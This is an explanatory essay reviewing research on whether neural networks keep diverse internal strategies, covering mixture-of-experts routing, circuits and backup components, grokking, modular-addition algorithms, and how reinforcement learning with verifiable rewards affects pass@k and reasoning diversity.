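Specialisation is harder to measure in large language models, because nobody knows in advance what the right division of labour would be. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that experts specialise in artificial data with clear clusters, but that it is uncertain whether this carries over to real language. Researchers have often looked for experts that specialise in subjects such as law or biology. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a few experts, which they call a "standing committee", handle much of the work in almost every subject.

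They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains. For each domain, they ranked the experts in a layer by average routing weight. An expert was a candidate for the committee if it ranked in the top k in at least eight of the nine domains (the threshold was more than 80%). They kept the candidates with the best combinations of high average rank and stable rank across domains. For each model, the table covers the three layers they present as representative.

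| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Committee size | Committee's share of routing | Share if use were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 3–4 | 61–71% | 5–6% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 2–3 | 30–44% | 3–5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 3–5 | 51–67% | 2–4% |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts that are always active. Its designers intended these to handle common knowledge so that the other experts could specialise, but a committee still formed among the others. Committee experts tended to process words like "the", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms went to a changing set of experts outside the committee.

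The study concludes that sparse routing naturally produces a central core of experts, and that balancing losses may work against this. If so, the convergence objection would be partly right, since a few generalist experts would handle most of the computation. But the evidence for a fixed core is weaker than the percentages suggest, because by default the study recorded routing only at the last token of each question. If the questions all ended with the same request for an answer, that token would probably go to similar experts whatever the subject.

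Mouzouni's figures for OLMoE support this suspicion. Across all tokens in ordinary texts, the busiest expert in an average layer received less than 7% of the assignments, so any two experts would have received less than 14% together. In the committee study, two experts in OLMoE's middle layer had 30% of the routing weight. Assignments and routing weight aren't identical measures, but the gap is large. Committee membership also depended on k, the number of experts used per token. When the researchers reduced k from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained.

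Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a different explanation for shared experts. A router only multiplies a token's representation by fixed weights, so tokens with similar representations must get similar scores. They confirmed this in five models. On their account, experts divide up the space of representations, and this division need not match the subjects people would use. If all the tokens in a text share some feature, such as grammatical structure, the router will keep sending them to the same experts.

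Their other results show that a prompt's subject is a poor predictor of routing. When different models answered the same maths question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. In deep layers, prompts on unrelated topics could activate almost the same experts while the model was reading them, but the patterns diverged once it began to write. A study that measures routing only at the end of a question would miss this difference.

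Experts can do different jobs that have no everyday names, so none of this shows that they have become alike. In some models, though, they do seem alike. The experts in Mistral's Mixtral model show little specialisation, which Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute to "upcycling", a method that starts the experts as copies of one trained network.

A more direct test is to remove experts and see whether the others can replace them. *The Illusion of Specialization* did this with the committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In the three layers reported as examples, removing the committee cut the model's share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model often gave no answer at all. This shows that the remaining experts in those layers couldn't replace the committees without further training. It doesn't show that committees are special, because the researchers acknowledge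 that they didn't compare this with removing other experts that were used as heavily.

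## Do rival strategies coexist inside one network?

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are separate components that a researcher can remove. In an ordinary network, researchers first have to find the parts. They usually look for a circuit, which *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) defines as a minimal set of connected components that performs the computation for one task. In a language model, these components are attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position.

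Nikankin and colleagues looked for the arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B by patching. They gave the model "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with its output for "21 + 17 =". A component mattered if this made the first answer less likely or the second more likely. They then tested the whole circuit by ablation, or disabling components. In this case, they replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over many arithmetic prompts. The circuit's faithfulness is

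(circuit's score − score with everything disabled) / (full model's score − score with everything disabled)

The result was 0.96 on average across the four basic operations, so the circuit did almost as well as the whole model.

A network may have more than one faithful circuit. If it contains two complete strategies, it can keep answering correctly when a researcher disables either one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that two circuits with little overlap can both be faithful if they contribute almost the same thing to the output. Two circuits may also be versions of the same strategy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits made of different components can be interchangeable, and calls this "phantom specialization".

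A more informative test is whether a circuit found on one kind of question also explains the model's answers to another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested pairs of variants of the same task, and circuits carried over in fewer than half of the pairs. In some pairs, neither variant's circuit worked on the other, which is good evidence of two mechanisms. But the size of a circuit's parts matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), when circuits are made of whole heads and layers, disabling one task's circuit harms an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit does. Circuits made of single neurons are more specific, but few of the same neurons appear from one example of a task to the next.

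### How a general rule replaces memorised answers

Small networks trained on modular addition sometimes get every training example right but fail on new ones until much later in training, a pattern called grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* attributes it to competition between two circuits, one that memorises the training answers and one that follows a general rule. Both fit the training data. Training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident, which takes larger weights, but weight decay penalises large weights. The general circuit can be equally confident with smaller weights, but it develops more slowly. The network therefore memorises first and later shifts to the general rule.

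The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. Suppose memorising carries a weight penalty of 0.01 per example, while the general rule carries a penalty of 20 however many examples there are. The general rule then has the lower penalty once there are more than 2,000 examples. Doubling weight decay doubles both penalties, so the crossover stays at 2,000.

The researchers confirmed this prediction by taking networks that had already learned the general rule and continuing to train them on only part of the data. Below a critical amount of data, accuracy on new examples fell to nearly zero. This threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The networks had gone back to memorising, even though nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted the rule. Optimization pressure did remove a strategy here, but the one that remained was much worse on new examples.

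The losing circuit doesn't always disappear, because some weight penalties favour a mixture. With the paper's simulation settings, the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large as the general circuit does, and the best mixture makes the general circuit eight times as strong as the memorising one. When the researchers trained 200 real networks on slightly more than the estimated critical amount of data, at least six ended with a mixture. One of these answered 83% of new examples correctly.

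Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because networks sometimes grok without it, though more slowly. The paper suggests that gradient descent may also favor efficient circuits. It also notes that modular addition is unusual because it has two distinct kinds of solution with nothing in between. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and none of these can replace the others.

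### Clocks, pizzas and several copies of one sum

The Clock and Pizza procedures that Zhong and colleagues described both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock adds the two numbers' angles. The Pizza finds the point halfway between them and checks which "slice" of the circle it falls in. If the inputs are a and b, and w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores for a possible answer c are

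Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the centre is halfway between 1 and 7, and also halfway between 2 and 8. The Pizza therefore gives the same output for both pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10.

Networks that used the Pizza compensated by running several copies, each with the numbers arranged around the circle in a different order. Pairs that were opposite each other on one circle were closer together on another, so the copies made different errors and worked like an ensemble. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in such a network, its accuracy was 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%.

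The same network contained three more circles that seemed suited to correcting the first three, but they had little effect on its answers and reached only 16.7% accuracy by themselves. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles helped early in training and that weight decay later pruned them. If so, weight decay weakened only the circles that were no longer useful.

Later work casts doubt on whether the Clock and the Pizza are different strategies. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed whole groups of neurons instead of single ones, including in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. The supposed Clock network arranged its inputs in the same flat disc as the Pizza network, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that a pure Clock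 is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* identifies the shared algorithm as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows that a few remainders can identify a number. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks' looser version, each circle favours a range of possible answers, and the correct one is where the ranges overlap. The paper proves that wrong answers become exponentially less likely as the number of circles grows. Networks rarely use a single circle because the correct answer then scores only slightly higher than the wrong ones.

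On this account, the circles are specialised parts of one strategy rather than rivals. The convergence objection is then roughly right that optimization leads to one strategy, since different networks learn the same algorithm, but it is wrong that the parts collapse into one, because several circles perform better than one.

### Many small rules in language models

Language models also combine partial answers when they do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic well. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, several such rules each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the model's answer. The researchers matched 91%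 of the most important neurons to at least one rule, and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

The heuristics already explained most of the model's arithmetic early in training. They showed no sign of having replaced an earlier method, and further training refined them without turning them into a single general procedure.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another works out that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95. Neither pathway could replace the other, since many numbers end in 5 and several are near 92. The convergence objection's weighted average therefore doesn't apply. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

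A model may also use one mechanism where a designer would expect several. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places around it. It uses the same 28 neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

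Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), a less technical account of this work, suggests that training favours such reuse because a network has a limited number of parameters. This is convergence across tasks. A separate mechanism for months might have avoided some errors, because on month questions that the model got wrong, it had often computed the correct sum and then failed to convert it into a month. But the shared mechanism has distinct parts, with groups of neurons that track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10.

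Researchers still disagree about how to describe addition in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic patterns like these as only part of the mechanism. The two accounts may overlap, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 implements a simple rule, and its response also repeats every ten numbers.

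### Strategies that cooperate and then compete

The parts in the arithmetic examples contribute different information, but *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies two strategies that could each do the whole task. A small network received two labeled handwritten characters and had to label a third. One of the first two was always another drawing of the third character, and each character kept the same label throughout training.

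The network could find the matching character and copy its label, which is a form of in-context learning, or it could remember the label from training. The memory strategy turned out to be a hybrid, because the network could give the remembered label only if that label also appeared in the example.

The researchers swapped the two labels to see which strategy the network was using. After the swap, matching gives the swapped label and memory gives the original one. Matching dominated at first, the two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, and then memory replaced matching completely. A researcher who examined the network only in the middle of training might have concluded that the coexistence was stable.

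The network had two layers. Both strategies used the second layer to copy a label, but they needed the first layer to do different things. To test whether the second layer had changed, Singh and colleagues put its final version into versions of the network from earlier in training. Except in the initial phase of training, this barely changed the network's behaviour, so the switch between strategies had happened in the first layer.

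Sharing the second layer also helped the matching strategy to form. A new network learned very slowly on data that only matching could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had ended up relying on memory. The memory strategy eventually won, but while it was still incomplete, it had helped matching to emerge. Once a network had fully developed the memory strategy, matching no longer emerged.

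Singh and colleagues summarise these interactions in a simplified loss:

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + αC

E₁ and E₂ are the errors of matching and memory, and μ is the lasting disadvantage of matching. C is positive when the network uses matching-specific and memory-specific parts at the same time, and α is the strength of the competition between them. Improving the parts that the strategies share reduces both errors. If μ is positive, the loss reaches zero only when memory is perfect and the network has dropped matching. If μ is zero, perfecting either strategy is enough, so the network ends up using the one that develops faster.

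This suggested a way to preserve the matching strategy. The researchers removed its disadvantage by making the matching character exactly the same drawing as the one to be labelled. Matching then persisted, and a larger, 12-layer network showed no sign of losing it either.

The experiment supports the convergence objection where two strategies do the same job and compete for the same layer. A small change to the data was enough to change which strategy won. The competition may depend on the network having few spare parts, and the simplified loss assumes this competition rather than explaining it.

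### Are backup components a kind of diversity?

Some components seem to take over when others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model choose "Mary". The model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and disabling these heads changes that gap by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

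Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component while the network is intact. Their method therefore measures how much more a head matters after the main heads are disabled. It scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact network. Disabling other groups of three heads with similar effects on the output didn't reveal the backups.

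*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that backup components are counterweights that already oppose the main component in the intact network, rather than reserves waiting to be used. Removing the main component releases this opposition, so the counterweight appears to step in.

They tested this by changing the main component's signal gradually while four language models judged whether statements were true. If λ is the strength of the signal, a counterweight's contribution to the correct answer should be

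own contribution + γλ

with a negative γ. For example, if its own contribution is 1 and γ is −2, it contributes −1 in the intact network, where λ = 1, and +1 once the signal is gone. A dormant backup would instead stay near its resting level until the signal became weak enough, and then switch on.

The responses were close to straight lines. Of the 81 candidate components the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could reach fitted the formula, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but a few backups could still be truly dormant. The candidates in the four larger models were components linked to words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for networks in general.

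Weight decay would gradually shrink a part that does nothing, but a counterweight always affects the output, so training can maintain it even if the network is never damaged. This would help explain why backups exist.

A backup head that copies the same name by the same method is only redundant. It would add diversity if it used a different method or made mistakes on different sentences. Counterweights differ in function from the components they oppose, but that doesn't make them rival strategies.

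### Similar networks can still be diverse inside

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different networks converge on the same way of representing the world as they become more capable, even if one learns from text and another from images. Researchers test this by checking whether two models place the same items close together.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can get higher similarity scores because of their size alone. They corrected for this with a baseline for how similar the networks would look by chance. Most of the apparent similarity in the overall arrangement of items then disappeared, but similarity in which items were neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed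 the overall similarity because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the highest score across many layers. They consider the question open.

Even strong agreement between models' representations may be weak evidence of how they reason. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in the layers that process the input and less alike in later computations. Their representations also agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks were even more similar than trained ones, so part of the similarity comes from their shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar representations aren't enough to show that models have found a single underlying reality.

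Even if the hypothesis is true, a single network could still contain many different parts. Two copies of OLMoE are identical, yet each has many separate experts. Two networks could also each collapse to one strategy and still differ, if one memorised its answers and the other learned the general rule. Similar representations don't guarantee similar computations either. Llama arranges the months in a circle but doesn't count around it, while another model could have the same circle and count around it.

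## Does reinforcement learning narrow a model's ways of reasoning?

A single language model can solve the same problem differently on different attempts, because it picks each token partly at random. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, could lose this variety late in training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct attempts more probable. Once the model has one reliable method, keeping a second does not increase its reward.

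### Entropy collapse

Researchers often track a model's variety with entropy. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability p, and the entropy is the sum of −p log p over all the tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

In entropy collapse, a model's entropy falls very low during reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the cause as a feedback loop. Training makes successful tokens more probable, so the model explores less, finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe collapse to worse calibration, meaning the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether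 it is right.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between entropy and accuracy R:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, for example, reducing entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy from 0.36 to 0.57, but reducing it further to zero raises accuracy only to 0.70. Entropy can't fall below zero, so accuracy can't rise any further under this formula.

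Reinforcement learning doesn't have to lower entropy. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the entropy is 0.50 nats. Moving ten percentage points to the more likely token lowers it to 0.33, while moving them to the less likely one raises it to 0.61. In the runs that Cui and colleagues studied, training mostly favoured tokens that were already likely.

They therefore restrained updates on the tokens that lowered entropy most. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to using their code, reports that one version kept entropy more than ten times as high as standard training did. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion, so some of the entropy that standard training removed was apparently useful. The formula therefore describes training without this kind of intervention.

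Entropy is also a poor measure of how many strategies a model uses. Suppose a model chooses between two methods with its first token, each half the time, and then writes the remaining 999 tokens with no randomness. Its average entropy is only about 0.0007 nats per token, even though it uses both methods equally. A model that always uses the same method could have much higher entropy because it varies the wording.

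### Better at one attempt, worse at 256

A more direct test is to give a model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A method that works only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 can detect strategies that a model hardly ever uses.

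Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after RLVR training. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
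| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement with one attempt came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss with 256 attempts came later. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns in programming and in problems that include images. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than the same model after reinforcement learning when both had 128 attempts per problem.

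The researchers also checked which problems each model could solve. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model hadn't solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. When the researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 hard school-level problems, they found valid reasoning for 24.

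Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model use its existing reasoning more reliably but does not give it new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Lower entropy only partly explains the trained model's lower pass@k. When the researchers raised the trained model's output entropy to match the base model's, its pass@k rose slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty of strength 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimal policy is itself collapsed when the penalty is this weak. Their argument explains why the penalty gave little protection against collapse, but not why it lowered pass@128.

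### Are the crossovers real?

Yue and colleagues' evidence depends on two curves crossing, with the trained model ahead when each model gets few attempts (k) at a problem and the base model ahead when each gets many. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that curves can cross by chance, and that separate error bars at each k can't show whether a crossing is real because neighbouring points come from the same attempts. Yang's test requires evidence of both a gain at small k and a loss at large k on the same problems. Of nine public models tested under the same length limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one passed, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of tests.

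The token limit matters because an attempt that runs out counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out on 30.6% of attempts and its trained version on 12.2%, and their curves didn't cross. The curves crossed at 16,000 tokens, but not convincingly, and at 32,000 the crossover was statistically supported.

Yang then tested four trained models with the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with one model's training data. The table shows each model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

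| Trained model | Parameters | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

So RLVR doesn't always make a model worse when it gets many attempts, and where it does, the loss can be small. But failing to detect a loss is weak evidence that there is none. In one of Yang's comparisons, the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size. Yang also trained four versions of one model with GRPO, a standard RLVR method, and measured them directly on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout,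 which fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, so they can't show how much the leading models lose.

### Which problems a trained model loses

Yang found that training affected hard problems unevenly. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none.

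Training made most hard problems easier, but the trained model solved fewer problems when given many attempts because it kept giving the same wrong answer on 2–3% of the previously solvable ones. More than 99% of these attempts ended normally, so the model hadn't run out of tokens. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct working, the trained model failed on most of these problems.

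Training can lower pass@k without lowering average accuracy if it raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, so its pass@256 is 92%. If training raises one success rate to 2% and lowers the other to zero, average accuracy remains 1%, but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

According to Yang, whether training helps or hurts on a problem depends on how the model's wrong answers were distributed beforehand. Suppose training sharpens the distribution by squaring the probability of each answer and rescaling the results to add up to one. The base model gives the right answer 20% of the time on two problems. On the first, its wrong answers are all the same, and the right answer's share falls to 6%. On the second, its errors are split equally among sixteen wrong answers, and the right answer's share rises to 50%.

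*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds the loss in problems that the base model rarely solves. In its simplified model, training can reinforce a wrong approach before a correct one has been sampled. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that eight attempts will all fail. As in module collapse, the better strategy loses because it is tried too few times.

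Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to the choice of training problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, and p is the chance that a single attempt is right. The gradient of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is close to zero once p is reasonably large. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, a rough estimate of p is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's answers.

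Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model and tested it on two benchmarks. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they instead trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. On such problems, training can only make the observed wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers.

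Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during standard training, while a larger number became unsolvable. They take this as evidence that RLVR extends what a model can do. The evidence is suggestive, but a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

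Improving old skills can also have much the same effect as learning a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of solving a problem falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time, it gets all ten right 0.6% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it gets all ten right 35% of the time. The model can then solve problems that were practically out of reach before, without having learned any new kind of step.

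These results don't show that the lost strategies are gone from the network. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changed models' final output probabilities without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. A model may therefore stop using a strategy in its answers but keep the machinery behind it, like the idle parts that disappear only if there is a penalty for keeping them.

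### Rewarding a set of answers

Whether narrowing counts as a mistake depends on how people use the model. Suppose problems of types A and B are equally common and look alike. One strategy always solves A and never B, and another solves B 90% of the time and never A. The table shows the chance of solving a random problem if the model chooses a strategy independently for each attempt.

| Share of attempts using the first strategy | One attempt | Two attempts |
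|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.495 | 0.581 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.724 |
| 0% | 0.450 | 0.495 |

The convergence objection is right when the model gets one attempt, and the model should then always use the first strategy, but an almost even mixture of strategies is best when it gets two. The second attempt matters only when the first one fails, so the score for two attempts isn't a weighted average of the strategies' separate scores.

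Training can account for this by rewarding each attempt for what it adds to the set. If one attempt uses the first strategy, another attempt with that strategy adds nothing, while one with the second strategy adds 0.45. The second strategy adds less as it becomes more common. At an even mixture, each strategy adds about 0.25, so training has almost no further effect on the mixture. A strategy's reward now depends on how rare it is, which removes one of the assumptions behind the selection argument.

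Two independent attempts still don't make full use of this diversity, because half the time both use the same strategy. A model that tried each strategy once would solve 95% of the problems. The benefit also requires a way to recognise the right answer. If a user receives one of the two answers at random, the even mixture scores 47.5%, which is worse than the first strategy alone.

Chen and colleagues cite several methods that train directly on pass@k, along with a 2025 paper in which Yu considers pass@k a better diagnostic of exploration than a training objective. One reason for caution is that, for any single problem, pass@k rises whenever pass@1 does, so the best policy for both is the one most likely to be right. Training on pass@k mainly shifts effort towards hard problems. If p is the chance that one attempt is correct and k = 8, the same small increase in p raises pass@k about 120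 times as much at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5. This training makes a model keep several strategies only when it can't distinguish the problems that need different ones, and it doesn't protect a second correct way to solve the same problem.

The method that Chen and colleagues propose gives most weight to problems the model has not been observed to solve and ignores those it often solves. On a set of olympiad problems, the base model had a pass@1 of 28.5% and a pass@256 of 78.5%. Their method raised pass@1 to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%. GRPO reached a higher pass@1, 39.6%, but its pass@256 fell below the base model's. With another training method, stopping after five training passes instead of twenty also preserved more of the model's pass@256, though pass@1 was a few points lower.

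Other researchers change the target distribution to include more than one good answer. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing the usual KL penalty with a different measure of how far the model has moved. GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the direction of the KL divergence isn't enough, because the optimum still concentrates on one kind of answer with common settings.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead give a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely produces. If that model makes one good answer fifteen times as likely as another, adding β log 15 to the rarer answer's reward makes the two equally likely at the optimum. With β = 0.001, the bonus is about 0.003. They report that their method made language models' answers more diverse without reducing quality. This suggests that collapse at the optimum is often a side effect of treating equally good answers as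 interchangeable, and that preserving them can require only a small change to the reward.

### Several voices in one attempt

The pass@k experiments compare separate attempts, but a model can also vary its approach within one attempt by trying a method, noticing a problem and starting again. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning models get much of their advantage this way, and that they simulate a conversation among people with different personalities and expertise.

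The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to six models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were reasoning models. The other four, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-32B and two versions of Llama, were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the reasoning and counted four conversational behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them.

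The share of texts that asked and answered questions was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3. The share that shifted perspective was 21.3 points higher, and the share that reconciled perspectives was 19.1 points higher. The differences between QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B were even larger. These figures compare answers to the same problems and adjust for length, so the differences aren't just a result of reasoning models' longer answers. The behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

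To test whether conversation helps, Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of simpler patterns called features. They picked a feature that is active on words such as "Oh!" when someone expresses surprise in a conversation. They strengthened this feature in a smaller model while the model played Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

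Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made all four conversational behaviours more common, but the model backtracked more too, and checked its results almost six more times per puzzle. The gain in accuracy may therefore come from checking more often, whether or not the text resembles a conversation. Random features linked to conversation improved accuracy by only about four percentage points more than random features that weren't, so most of the effect was specific to this feature.

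In another experiment, the researchers trained a small base model on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the right format, not any style of reasoning. Over 250 steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions to itself and objections became more common in its reasoning. By step 120, the model was using "we" to refer to itself, and Gemini identified two characters in its reasoning, one methodical and the other inclined to trial and error.

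The researchers also trained copies of the model on example solutions before reinforcement learning began. Copies that had seen solutions written as dialogues then learned faster than copies that had seen monologues about the same problems, reaching about 38% accuracy at step 40, compared with 28%. With a small Llama model, the accuracies at step 150 were 40% and 18%. This is good evidence that the form of the reasoning matters, although it comes from small models and mostly from one arithmetic game.

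Kim and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. A model could simulate the same argument between the same two characters on every attempt and always reach the same answer. RLVR would then have increased variety within each attempt while reducing it across attempts.

The example with two types of problem suggests why this might happen. If a model can try the first strategy, check the result and switch to the second when the check fails, it solves 95% of problems in a single attempt. A reward for one correct answer then favours keeping both strategies, because the model can try both within that attempt. The convergence objection depends on the assumption that each attempt uses only one strategy, and long reasoning allows an attempt to use more.

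### Are the voices separate parts?

A character in a text isn't necessarily a sub-system. One novelist can write a quarrel between five people, and one set of weights can produce both an objection and the reply to it. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the model resembles a group in discussion or a single mind imagining one.

The steering experiment does not separate the voices either, because a single feature increased all four behaviours together. It also activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, which shows the variety isn't only in the wording. To show that a sceptical voice is a separate part, a researcher would have to disable it and find that objections disappeared while the other voices continued. Kim and colleagues didn't report such a test.

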